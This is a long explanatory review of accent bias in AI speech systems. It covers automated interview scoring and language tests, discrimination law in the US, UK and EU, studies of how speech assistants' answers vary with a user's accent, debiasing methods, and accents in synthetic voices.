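Many employers use one-way interviews, in which applicants record answers to on-screen questions without an interviewer. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023), the software transcribes the answers and compares them with interviews given by current employees the company considers successful. Axios reports that some companies score answers for clarity, keywords or sentiment. General-purpose language models have made such tools easier to build. *Invisible Filters* (2025) points out that companies that once avoided AI hiring tools because of cost or technical difficulty can now connect to a model over the internet.

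Hiring software can put an applicant at a disadvantage without measuring her accent. For example, an applicant might say "I test payment software" and drop the final t of "test". If the speech recogniser writes "tess", a keyword search misses her main qualification. Even if the transcript is correct, she may lose points because the successful employees she is compared with phrase things differently.

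Language tests measure pronunciation on purpose. A classic method, which Silke Witt and Steve Young published in 2000, uses a speech recogniser to calculate the "goodness of pronunciation" of each sound. The program knows which word the test-taker was supposed to say and finds the stretch of audio for each sound in it. In simplified form, the score is:

goodness(sound) = average over the slices of log P(intended sound | audio)

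If a speaker says "pen" and the recogniser gives the intended vowel a probability of 0.8 throughout, the score is −0.22. If the speaker's "pen" sounds like "pin" and the probability is 0.1, the score is −2.30. An American from a region where "pen" and "pin" sound the same would get the same low score as a learner who had mispronounced the word.

Scores depend on whose speech the recogniser learned from. A recogniser that identifies one group's sounds less consistently will tend to be less certain about them, which lowers that group's marks when scores are based on certainty. Developers can reduce the problem by training on many accents or by calibrating the scores against those of human examiners, though examiners may also prefer some accents.

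A native English speaker can do badly in an automated English test. In 2017 the *Guardian* reported on Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet with two university degrees, who took Pearson's computer-marked test to stay in Australia. She scored 74 for oral fluency but needed 79 for her visa. Pearson defended its test and pointed to the high score immigration authorities required. Nobody established that her Irish accent caused the result, and fluency scores also depend on pace and pauses.

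### Models that hear the applicant

A speech language model receives the recording and can judge both what a speaker said and how they said it. *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study from October 2026, examined four such models and five accents in job interviews, presentations and English tests. The models gave each recording two scores from 1 to 7, one for content and one for delivery.

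The researchers used synthetic voices so that they could give every accent the same scripts. But a voice generator may produce some accents less clearly than others, so a lower score might reflect a bad imitation. The study therefore also used recordings of 52 human speakers, although these speakers differ in pitch, pace and manner as well as accent, a problem in every verbal-guise test. A gap in scores that appears with both kinds of voice is harder to dismiss than one that appears with only one kind.

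Some of the models' comments described speakers as having "mumbled", even though the models could transcribe the speech accurately. This accuracy makes transcription errors a much less likely explanation for the low scores. Kadoma and colleagues showed that human viewers mark speakers down for errors in subtitles, and a model that transcribes an answer incorrectly might similarly rate it as incoherent.

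An accurate transcript doesn't prove that the speech was clear to the model. A model can guess an indistinct word from the words around it. It may also process a recording differently when asked to grade it than when asked to transcribe it. The comment about mumbling may not be the real reason for the score, because models can produce plausible explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer. An accurate transcript combined with a comment about mumbling is good evidence against simple mishearing, but it doesn't establish that a stereotype caused the score.

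The Washington researchers also analysed acoustic distance, a measure of how different two accents sound. If scores fall steadily as accents get further from the one the model was trained on most, unfamiliarity is a likely cause. If two equally distant accents receive different scores, the model has probably learned something about their prestige or their speakers. Acoustic distance cannot fully separate these explanations, because the accents furthest from mainstream American English often have low prestige in the United States too.

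The study's scores apply to the four models it tested. Developers have released newer models since, and these could do better or worse, as happened with speech recognisers.

#### Whether a lower delivery score can be fair

A defender of these systems could argue that delivery should include how easy a speaker is to understand. Someone hiring for a call centre has a legitimate interest in whether customers will understand the applicant. On this view, a lower delivery score for a heavy accent may be accurate.

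The argument works only if the score measures how well people understand the speaker, which is different from how strong the accent is. In 1995 Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing asked native English speakers to write down what Mandarin speakers said in English and to rate their accents. The listeners rated many recordings as heavily accented even though they had transcribed them perfectly. Researchers have since distinguished intelligibility (how much listeners understand), comprehensibility (how easy they find it) and accentedness (how different the speech sounds from their own), which a single "delivery" score can mix together.

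Content scores are a stricter test of accent bias than delivery scores. Two recordings of the same script contain the same reasoning, examples and facts. If a model transcribes both correctly but gives one a lower content score, the speaker's intelligibility can't justify the difference. If only the delivery scores differ, intelligibility might still justify the difference, and researchers have to test this by measuring how well human listeners understand the same recordings.

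A model's difficulty understanding a speaker can't replace the judgment of human listeners. In *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents*, the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, while that of human experts did not. An employer who uses a model to decide whether customers will understand an applicant may instead be measuring whether the model understands the applicant.

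Automatic scores can also measure accent when their developers meant to measure something else. Companies that build artificial voices use a program called UTMOS to predict how natural a voice will sound to people. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) ran it on recordings of Japanese people speaking English. UTMOS tended to rate the less proficient speakers as less natural, even though all the speech was human. Less proficient speakers may also hesitate more or use a flatter rhythm, so accent may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a developer who picked the highest-scoring voice would tend to pick one with a weaker foreign accent.

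Video adds another possible source of bias. In Rubin's experiment, students who saw a photograph of a Chinese woman reported more of an accent in the same American voice. Kim, Yoo and colleagues tested for this effect in models that process both sound and images in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026), pairing identical audio with different faces in English and Korean settings. They report that the faces interfered with the models' judgements of speech, and did so differently in the two cultures. An employer could avoid this by giving the model only the audio, and could avoid much of the accent's influence by giving it only a transcript checked for errors.

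*VIBE* (2026), which tested several kinds of request, found that accent changed models' responses least when the models reviewed a job candidate. But even a small average shift can matter in hiring, where a one-point difference in score may decide who gets an interview.

### What the law says about accents

American, British and EU discrimination laws don't list accent as a protected characteristic. A person has to connect their accent to something the law does protect, such as national origin, ethnicity or race, and employers can sometimes justify a requirement for clear speech. The Pulitzer Center article simplifies this when it states that if hiring software understands people with accents less well, this is discrimination by national origin and illegal in the United States.

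#### The United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race or national origin. Courts recognise that an employer can use a foreign accent as a cover for such discrimination. They allow an employer to reject someone because of an accent only when it interferes materially with the person's ability to do the job.

The leading case shows that whether an employer can lawfully reject someone over their accent depends heavily on the job. Manuel Fragante, who had emigrated from the Philippines, applied to be a clerk at Honolulu's motor vehicle office in the 1980s. He scored highest of more than 700 people on the written test, but the city rejected him after two interviewers found his accent hard to understand. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled for the city because the clerk would spend the day answering questions from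 the public, in person and by telephone.

A general delivery score fits badly with this rule. The court asked whether Fragante could communicate well enough for one particular post, but a score from 1 to 7 also ranks people who are far above any reasonable minimum. The difference between a 5 and a 6 may not affect whether customers understand the speaker. An employer would also have to defend using the same score for a job that involves little talking.

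Under the rule on disparate impact, applicants can challenge a particular hiring practice without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. They must show that the practice disadvantages a protected group, and the employer must then prove that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, applicants can win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt. For interview software, that might mean having a person check the transcript.

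Applicants now have less help from the federal government in using this route. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close its pending cases of this kind. Applicants can still sue privately, but few have access to the software or to other applicants' scores. State law may help in some places, such as Illinois, where a law in force since 1 January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

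Tests in education come under a different part of the Civil Rights Act, Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. If a speaking test unintentionally penalises an accent, a student therefore has a weaker claim than a job applicant would.

#### The United Kingdom and the European Union

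Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits race discrimination and defines race to include nationality and ethnic or national origins. In a 2024 case involving the University of Hertfordshire, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that comments about a Brazilian-born employee's accent could count as harassment related to race, because an accent can be an important part of national or ethnic identity. The Act also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a rule that an employer applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

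The Act doesn't protect social class, so the candidates with southern working-class accents in the English hiring experiment would have had no obvious claim if a law firm had marked them down. A Scot might have a claim against an English employer, because British courts treat Scottish and English as different national origins. The law gives more protection against some accent penalties than others, for reasons unrelated to the size of the penalties.

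Under British data protection rules in force since February 2026, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone entirely by computer must tell them about it and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. A rejected job applicant could use these rights to find out that software had scored the interview. However, the rules may not apply if a recruiter meaningfully reviewed the software's ranking before approving it.

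An EU directive from 2000 prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment and education. The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates or students as high-risk, and will require its providers to examine training data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

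Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from their voices or faces at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could cover a delivery score based on how anxious an applicant sounds, but probably not sentiment analysis of a written transcript, which doesn't use the voice.

#### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They represented D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who worked for the software company Intuit. When she applied for a promotion, Intuit asked her to complete a video interview on a platform from the interview software company HireVue.

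According to the complaint, D.K. asked for human captioning because automatic captions might be unreliable, and Intuit refused. She didn't get the promotion and received feedback that she should practise "active listening". Her lawyers argued that automated speech recognition works worse for Deaf speakers and for people who aren't white, and that the interview discriminated on the basis of both disability and race.

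HireVue called the complaint baseless and said that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in the interview. D.K. knew what the platform had asked her and what feedback she received, but she could not see whether software had scored her answers, which is an obstacle for anyone who suspects a machine of marking down their accent. If it had not, her remaining claim would concern the captions and the refusal to provide a human captioner, which disability law covers either way.

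## How an assistant's answers change with the user's accent

A speech language model receives a user's accent along with the question, and the accent may influence its answer. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant how to get a deposit back has no reason to expect this because the assistant, unlike interview software, isn't supposed to judge the people who use it.

Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, distinguish two ways an assistant's answers can go wrong depending on the user's accent. The assistant may fail to hold a usable conversation, such as by replying off topic or giving up after a few words. Or it may understand the question but respond to one person with a stereotype or less substantial advice than it gives others. Better speech recognition should help with failed conversations, but not with less substantial advice.

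### Forty questions in twelve voices

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the voice-cloning experiment described earlier, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested whether a speaker's accent led to less substantial advice. They used 40 questions about everyday situations, such as asking for a raise, renting a home and reporting a safety problem, and added a version of each with hesitations. They generated every version in six accents, with one male-sounding and one female-sounding voice per accent. Three models answered each of the 960 recordings, giving 2,880 answers.

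An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 5 without being told the speaker's accent. Across the three models combined, helpfulness did not differ reliably by accent (p = 0.33, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about a third of the time). Formality, condescension and how competent the user was assumed to be did not differ reliably either.

A difference between accents appeared when the same judge compared answers in pairs. Both answers in a pair came from the same model and responded to the same question, asked in voices of the same gender but different accents. The judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Answers to Eastern European voices won 31.6 percent of their comparisons on helpfulness, the lowest rate of any accent.

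That figure sounds worse than it is, because many comparisons were ties. The Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, so they won 43 percent of those that weren't ties. Chance would rarely produce a split that uneven (p = 0.007). But the researchers tested the accent that had come last out of six, and correcting for that choice would raise the p-value to about 0.04.

The female-sounding Eastern European voice received particularly low-rated answers. They averaged 3.15 for helpfulness, compared with about 3.53 for the male-sounding Eastern European voice and 3.62, the highest score, for the female-sounding Southern British voice. With US and Southern British accents, the female-sounding voice received better answers than the male-sounding one. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues describe this as an intersectional effect, in which accent and gender together produce a disadvantage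 that neither explains alone.

The "Eastern European woman" is a single cloned voice, though. Finding out whether other Eastern European women get the same treatment would require many more speakers per accent.

Answers that scored 1 or 2 for helpfulness tended to be vague, and they were about half as long as answers that scored 4 or 5 (a median of 269 characters, against 517). Answers to the Eastern European woman's voice scored this low 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the Southern British woman's. The weaker answers were rarely rude. When the judge compared answers for respectfulness, 88 percent of the comparisons were ties.

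Answer quality depended far more on the model than on the user's accent. Of the 879 low-scoring answers, 568 came from OmniVinci, 307 from LFM2-Audio and only four from Qwen3-Omni. LFM2-Audio had the widest gap between accents, with its answers scoring 0.59 points higher for Southern British voices than for Eastern European ones. It was also the model that transcribed badly, getting 15 percent of words wrong for Southern British voices and 57 percent for Eastern European ones, so its gap in helpfulness may partly come from misunderstanding what users said.

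### Human and AI judges

The 18 human raters mentioned earlier had a different task. In each round, a person read four answers given to different accents and picked the most and least helpful. The researchers converted these choices into a "worth" for each accent, which predicts how often people would prefer one answer to another:

P(A preferred to B) = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

| Accent of the question | Worth of the answers |
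|---|---|
| Indian | 0.249 |
| Mainstream US | 0.202 |
| Latin American | 0.157 |
| Southern British | 0.152 |
| Chinese | 0.126 |
| Eastern European | 0.114 |

By this formula, people would prefer the answer given to a US voice over the one given to an Eastern European voice about 64 percent of the time. The differences between US English and both Eastern European and Chinese accents were statistically reliable. But Indian English ranked highest, and the prestigious Southern British accent did no better than Latin American, so the ranking doesn't simply put native speakers first.

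Gemini's choices in a similar task, with six answers at a time, showed no reliable differences. It chose the answer to the Eastern European accent as the worst in 52 of 238 sets, when an even split would be about 40. On the 44 sets judged by both people and Gemini, the two agreed on the worst answer 61 percent of the time and on the best 52 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to these differences than AI judges. They may be right, but the comparison was uneven because people produced 420 rankings and Gemini only 238, and Gemini had to sort more answers at once. A safer conclusion is that a gap may exist even when an AI judge doesn't find one. AI judges are still useful for picking out, from thousands of answers, the ones people should read.

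Measures that don't need a judge can give different results again. For the voice-conversion paper, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used the same accents and models and measured how closely each answer matched the topic of the question. LFM2-Audio's answers matched the topic more closely for the Eastern European woman's voice (0.77) than for the man's (0.65), but were 18 words shorter on average for her. Whether she was served worse depends on the measure, and neither one assesses the quality of the advice.

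### Real voices and open-ended requests

*VIBE* avoids cloned voices by using recordings of 406 second-language speakers of English, who all read the same paragraph. Their first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. The researchers played the recordings to 12 models and gave each model five tasks:

- suggest three hobbies for the speaker
- write a story about an imaginary person for the speaker
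- profile the speaker as a customer in a luxury shop
- cast the speaker in a television show
- assess the speaker as a job candidate

Another language model then extracted details such as hobbies and occupations from the answers. A person checked a sample of these details and agreed with 97 percent of them. The researchers could then test whether the mix of suggestions differed with the speaker's accent.

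They measured this with a normalised total variation distance, or nTVD. For each group, the calculation compares the share of answers containing each value, such as "cooking", with the average share over all groups:

distance of a group = ½ × sum over all values of |share in that group − average share|

nTVD = 100 × average distance / (1 − 1/number of groups)

Suppose a model suggests cooking to 60 percent of one group and hiking to the other 40 percent, and does the reverse for a second group. The average is 50 percent for each hobby. Each group is 10 points away from the average on both hobbies, so its distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. With two groups, the divisor is 1 − ½ = 0.5, and the score is 100 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 20. A score of 0 means every group gets the same mix, and 100 means no two groups share a single suggestion.

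With two groups, the score is also the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change to match the other's. The highest score in *VIBE*, 46, came from comparing men and women. It means that 54 percent of the suggestions overlapped, although *VIBE* describes the groups as having hardly any overlap.

An nTVD score measures how much a model's answers differ between groups, not whether one group gets worse answers. Recommending chess to Russian speakers and football to Spanish speakers would raise the score just as much as giving one group worse advice. The score is also above zero by chance whenever a model's answers vary from speaker to speaker. The researchers therefore shuffled the speakers between groups 10,000 times and checked whether the real grouping gave a higher score than the shuffled ones.

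They then repeated the test on a second collection, L2-ARCTIC, in which 24 speakers from six first-language backgrounds each read the same 400 sentences. The table shows the average score of the 12 models and how many had a gap too large to attribute to chance.

| Task | Score, 406 speakers | Models with a reliable gap | Score, 24 speakers | Models with a reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 12.3 | 6 | 8.3 | 7 |
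| Luxury shop | 11.7 | 3 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Story | 9.9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 |
| Casting | 8.3 | 3 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Job candidate | 2.3 | 1 | 2.0 | 7 |

With the larger group of speakers, answers differed reliably by accent in 19 of the 60 combinations of model and task. Two models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and the smaller version of Gemma 3n, showed no reliable accent difference on any task. In a separate test that used recordings of actors, answers differed reliably by gender in 53 of 60 combinations. There is therefore evidence that these models respond to accent, but it is much less consistent than the evidence that they respond to gender.

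The scores can be misleading without the shuffling test. The smaller Gemma's score of 16.4 for hobbies could easily be due to chance, while Step-Audio-2-mini's score of only 5.6 reflected a reliable difference.

In the second collection, hobbies again had the highest average score and job candidates the lowest, and models that reacted more to accent in one collection tended to do so in the other (a rank correlation of 0.76). Results for individual models were less consistent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the highest score of all for hobbies with the 406 speakers, but showed no reliable difference on any task with the 24 speakers in the second collection. That collection had only four speakers for each first language, so the test could have missed a real difference.

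The tasks also encouraged the models to use the voice. The hobby prompt told them to rely on "the implicit context from the audio", and the casting prompt asked about the speaker's delivery. Everyone read the same paragraph about fetching food and toys from a shop, which gave little other information about the speaker. The results therefore show what a model does when it has almost nothing but the voice to go on, much like the trial in which Hofmann's models had only a defendant's dialect. A real user who wants a hobby would probably give other relevant details, such as a bad knee or a budget.

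### Why the job candidates came out nearly equal

A model can get a low nTVD score by giving everybody the same answer, so the low scores for job candidates don't necessarily contradict the University of Washington study described earlier, in which speech models gave some accents lower interview scores. According to *VIBE*, most models described nearly every candidate as moderately competent and worth average pay. Four of the 12 models scored exactly zero on the larger group of speakers.

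A bland verdict was sensible because the "interview answer" was someone reading about an errand, and a model can't use that to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. The models in the Washington study were given interview answers and had to score the delivery, so they couldn't ignore the voice.

The categories in *VIBE* were also much coarser. Two applicants who would get 5 and 4 out of 7 might both count as a "solid mid-level contributor", so a gap that decides who gets the job would disappear from the results. Seven models did show small but reliable differences between candidates when tested with the 24 speakers, who each provided many more recordings. The low average is therefore not good evidence that speech models assess applicants fairly.

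### What multiple-choice tests can miss

Two tests in which models chose from a fixed set of answers found weaker effects. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered general-knowledge questions in English, Chinese and Korean. Synthetic voices read the questions in seven accents, including American, British and Indian English.

Accent barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in English. With the male voice and the usual order of options, it correctly answered 82 percent of questions asked in an American accent, 81 percent in a British one and 80 percent in an Indian one. With the female voice, accuracy was highest for the British accent. Reversing the order of the four options often had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 0.5 to 6.75 points.

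The largest accent gap was in Chinese. With the female voice and the answer options reversed, Gemini answered 64 percent of questions correctly when they were asked in a Beijing accent and 58 percent in a north-eastern one. With the male voice, the gap was a quarter of a percentage point, so the larger gap is weak evidence that accent affected the answers.

A model can get similar total scores across voices even when many of its answers change. When Wei and colleagues varied the accent or gender of the voice, agreement between the models' answers to the same question was moderate to substantial, with scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. An individual user may therefore get a wrong answer that she wouldn't have got in another voice, even if no group does worse on average.

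*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a well-known test of stereotypes, in which a model hears a short story and answers a question about the people in it. For example, a story might say that a rich student cheated in an exam and a poor one didn't, and a biased model might still name the poor student as the cheater. The researchers recorded each story in 16 synthetic voices, four for each combination of gender and American or British accent.

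Qwen2-Audio's answers were much the same for both accents. LLaMA-Omni's differed reliably in two of 11 categories, gender identity and socioeconomic status, but its bias scores in those categories moved by only 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points. Choi and colleagues had expected Qwen2-Audio to be more sensitive to accent because its audio encoder was trained together with the rest of the model. A model's design therefore seems to be a poor guide to how a user's accent will affect its answers.

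These results provide little evidence about how assistants treat most users with a stigmatised accent, because American and British English are both prestigious and the speaker in VoiceBBQ is only a narrator describing other people. Multiple-choice questions also record only which option the assistant chooses. When two tenants with different accents ask about the deadline for returning a deposit, an assistant might choose the correct option for both, but in an ordinary conversation tell only one of them how to enforce it.

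An advantage of multiple-choice tests is that nobody has to decide what counts as a helpful answer. The weak accent effects they find are good evidence that accent doesn't greatly change these models' knowledge of facts, but they don't contradict the evidence that advice can become vaguer.

### Whether the assistant completes the task

Customer service offers a more practical measure, because researchers can check whether the assistant changed the order or refunded the money. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers phoned voice agents from three companies about 114 retail problems. A call counted as successful only if the agent made the right changes in the shop's database and told the customer what they needed to know.

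With clear American speech, OpenAI's agent succeeded in 71 percent of calls, xAI's in 48 percent and Google's in 45 percent. When the researchers changed only the callers' accents, OpenAI's rate fell to 60 percent, still the highest of the three. xAI's fell to 30 percent, while Google's was almost unchanged at 44 percent.

These differences are uncertain. When Ray and colleagues added noise and interruptions as well as accents, xAI's agent succeeded 39 percent of the time, more often than with accents alone. Harder calls shouldn't make an agent more successful, so a difference of several points is probably due to chance. The callers also had synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues treat the accent results as indicative. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

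Many failures began when the agent tried to confirm the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after callers spelled them out, and then couldn't help the callers any further. A caller in this position doesn't get her refund, even though the agent hasn't stereotyped her. A small recognition error can therefore matter more in a telephone call than in a general-knowledge quiz, where a model may work out the question from the other words.

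### Hearing an answer in someone else's voice

For the voice-conversion paper, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues built a system that lets people speak to an assistant and hear their own words in a voice with a different accent or gender. In one study, 24 people used the system, and in another, 19 people only listened to recorded conversations. All of them spoke English as their first language.

The researchers chose the assistant's replies in advance. Some were harmless and others potentially concerning, such as telling the user to repeat the question in English. People who spoke through a converted voice rated the harmless replies as more acceptable than the listeners did (3.73 compared with 3.27 out of 5) and trusted them more (3.51 compared with 3.06). The two groups differed both in whether they took part in the conversation and in whose voice they heard, so the converted voice may not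 be the cause of the higher ratings.

Overall, people with a converted voice and listeners did not differ reliably in how they rated the concerning replies. In the housing scenario, however, people with a converted voice rated the concerning reply at 1.17 for acceptability, while listeners rated it at 3.44. This gap may mean that people recognise bad treatment more easily when it seems directed at them, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of one scenario in a small study.

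Several participants attributed the replies they got to the voice they used. One said, "The AI was more gentle because I had a more feminine voice," and another thought it took male voices more seriously. But the researchers had assigned the replies to voices at random, so a participant's voice could not have caused the reply. The study is a warning about complaints based on a single conversation. Users may miss real bias because they have nothing to compare a reply with, and they may also mistake a chance difference for bias.

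### When adapting to an accent helps

An assistant can sometimes serve people better by treating them differently. A caller who keeps asking the assistant to repeat itself may want it to speak more slowly. Someone who says "chemist" may prefer to hear "chemist" rather than "drugstore". A good answer about making a will depends on whether Scottish or English law applies, because the two differ.

The caller's request for repetition and the shopper's choice of word, however, are better evidence than their accents. A man with a Glaswegian accent might live in Leeds, and the assistant can find out by asking. If it guesses from his accent instead, he may follow the wrong country's rules without knowing that it guessed. An assistant that slows down for every Nigerian accent would eventually patronise someone who has spoken English all her life.

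Changing how an assistant presents an answer is also less risky than changing the advice. Simpler sentences can help a learner, as long as they still include the deadline and the right to appeal. The low-scoring answers in *The Voice Behind the Words* lacked specific advice, and leaving that out doesn't help any user. Suggesting cheaper flats or manual jobs because of an accent is stereotyping, even if the wording is kind.

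In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) propose that a model should adapt to a speaker's demographic group only when the user explicitly asks. They tested eight speech models on age and gender, but left accent out of their tests of personalisation and stereotyping because they could not define the right way to adapt to an accent without making assumptions about a person's language background, preferences or culture.

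Their rule is sensible for advice but probably too strict for delivery. Someone who says "sorry?" twice hasn't explicitly asked for slower speech, but slowing down is a reasonable response, whatever her accent.

Some tests reward models for adapting to a speaker's accent or dialect without being asked. Ambilduke and colleagues point out that SD-Eval gives credit for mimicking the speaker's accent, which has its own problems. In *DialectS2S* (2026), an AI judge scored spoken assistants partly on whether they used the right dialect. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 4.65 out of 5 in Mandarin, 3.12 in Sichuanese and 3.11 in the Tianjin dialect. An accurate reply in standard Mandarin could lose marks, so the gap doesn't show how much worse the information was. Some Sichuanese speakers would welcome a reply in their dialect, but others might prefer standard Mandarin for a question about tax.

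A test for unwanted inferences would check whether a model makes things up about the speaker. *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026) includes plausible statements about people's social roles or intentions that the recording doesn't support. It also tests whether models interpret similar short phrases differently depending on the accent.

#### Models that seem fair because they don't notice

A model that treats all accents alike may do so because it does not recognise them. Ambilduke and colleagues found a similar problem with age. Voxtral identified only 13 percent of elderly voices correctly, and it chose stereotyped descriptions of elderly speakers 49 percent of the time, about the rate expected of an unbiased model. When the researchers stated the speaker's age in writing, Voxtral chose the stereotyped descriptions 76 percent of the time.

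Other models recognised the speaker's age but didn't use it in their answers. Qwen3-Omni identified 88 percent of elderly voices and chose the stereotype 53 percent of the time. When the prompt stated the age, it chose the stereotype 85 percent of the time. The stereotype was already in the language model, but the voice alone was not enough to trigger it.

The same could happen with accents, although nobody has shown that it does. When asked to identify accents, the three models in *The Voice Behind the Words* mistook almost all of them for mainstream US English. A later model that recognises accents better might give more useful pronunciation lessons but also stereotype more, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

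### Removing the accent before the model answers

The simplest way to keep an accent from influencing an answer is to convert the speech to text first, as a cascade does. Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n transcribe each question before answering it. Both models gave more consistent answers across accents and genders this way than when they answered directly from the audio.

Giving the language model a transcript instead of the recording works only if the transcript is right, because the model can't check it against the audio. The transcript also omits tone, so the model may miss that a caller is frightened or joking. The text can still reveal where someone comes from, through dialect or a remark such as "I moved here from Poland".

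Developers can also try to remove information about a speaker's characteristics inside a speech language model. In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) did this for gender by applying adversarial training, described earlier as a way to hide accents from speech recognisers, to each model's audio encoder. They suggest that the method could also work for accents.

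Researchers measured bias by asking the model which of two words, such as "collaborative" or "independent", better described the speaker. A score of 0 means the choice didn't depend on the speaker's gender. A score of 0.24 means the odds of choosing the stereotypically masculine word were about 27 percent higher for a man's voice than for a woman's. The table shows each model's score before and after the training.

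| Model | Gender identified correctly | Bias score | General audio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% → 46.0% | 0.40 → 0.10 | 42.1% → 46.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% → 54.5% | 0.24 → 0.10 | 75.0% → 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96.4% → 50.8% | 0.25 → 0.18 | 75.3% → 73.5% |

Bias fell in all three models, with little loss in their general understanding of audio. But the models may still have had information about the speaker's gender. Nemotron declined to name the gender 37 percent of the time, but was right 81 percent of the time when it answered. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy was close to chance because it called 95.5 percent of speakers female. Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron also used the wrong pronoun for people more often than before. Developers who check only whether a model can name an accent could likewise wrongly conclude that they had removed the accent information.

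Accent is probably harder to remove than gender. Much of what makes a voice sound male or female is its pitch, which English rarely uses to tell one word from another, while an accent lies in the vowels and consonants. A model that detects that a speaker pronounces "pen" like "pin" can treat both words as possible, and training it to ignore the accent might take away that clue. An assistant that can't detect accents also can't help an actor prepare an accent for a part or explain to a learner why people mishear her.

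Al Ali and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, in which the model could still recognise gender but would ignore it unless the user asked about it. They trained a copy of each original model to imitate the gender-blind version on questions where gender was irrelevant. Qwen3-Omni kept its near-perfect recognition of gender, but its bias score fell only from 0.24 to 0.22. Qwen2-Audio's bias score fell more, from 0.40 to 0.23, but its recognition of gender also fell, from 81.5 to 70.4 percent. A similar compromise for accents would let an assistant respond to a learner's vowels in a pronunciation lesson but ignore them when she asks about her deposit.

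## Which accents synthetic voices have, and how accents are converted

Even an assistant that ignores the user's accent has to reply in some accent. A company records, copies or generates the assistant's voice, and the choice of voice determines, for example, whether the r in "car" is silent.

### How a synthesiser gets an accent

A speech synthesiser predicts the sounds in a text, how long each one lasts and how the pitch moves, then generates the audio. All three vary with accent. A system trained on one Glaswegian actor will pronounce the r in "car" because she did, without anyone writing a rule for it.

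Recording an actor for every accent is expensive, so developers often train one system on thousands of speakers and specify which accent it should use. They can label each training recording "Irish" or "Indian" and supply the same label when they want new speech. Few recordings have reliable labels, so *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) uses software that estimates where in the world a speaker comes from. Checking existing labels against these estimates improved the synthetic accents, and the estimates also worked as labels where there were none. But location is only a rough guide to accent, since people move and accents vary even within a city such as London.

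Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Accent Vector*, avoid accented recordings altogether. To give English a Spanish accent, for instance, a developer would train an existing synthesiser further on Spanish and see how its internal settings change. Adding part of that change gives accented English:

new settings = original settings + α × (settings after Spanish training − original settings)

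A larger α makes the accent stronger. The method treats a foreign accent as the habits of one language carried into another. That fits a beginner better than it fits someone from Delhi who learned English from other Indians and shares their conventions.

Voice cloning takes the accent from a reference recording, which may last only three seconds. Other systems follow a written instruction, such as "a young man with a South African accent". These systems seem to offer the widest choice of accents but are often the least dependable. In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked seven open systems for six accents, generated 3,000 recordings per accent with each system, and used a classifier to identify the accents. North American was the only accent that all seven produced reliably, with at least 74 percent of recordings recognised as such. British English usually came second.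 At least four systems did worse than chance (one in six) on each of the Australian or New Zealand, South African and South Asian accents, and six did so on the Germanic accent.

A score below chance suggests that a system mostly defaulted to another accent, although the classifier may also be worse at recognising some accents than others. Two of the seven systems are versions of Parler-TTS, which *AccentBox* (Zhong, Richmond and colleagues, 2024) had described as unable to generate accents on request. That limitation could explain at most two of the six systems' failures on the Germanic accent.

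### Why a cloned voice drifts towards the majority accent

Suppose somebody uses a three-second sample to clone the voice of a woman from Dundee, and the sample contains no r after a vowel. The system has to predict how she would say "first". If it was trained mostly on American speech, it may use an American vowel, and the word will be in her voice without her Dundee accent.

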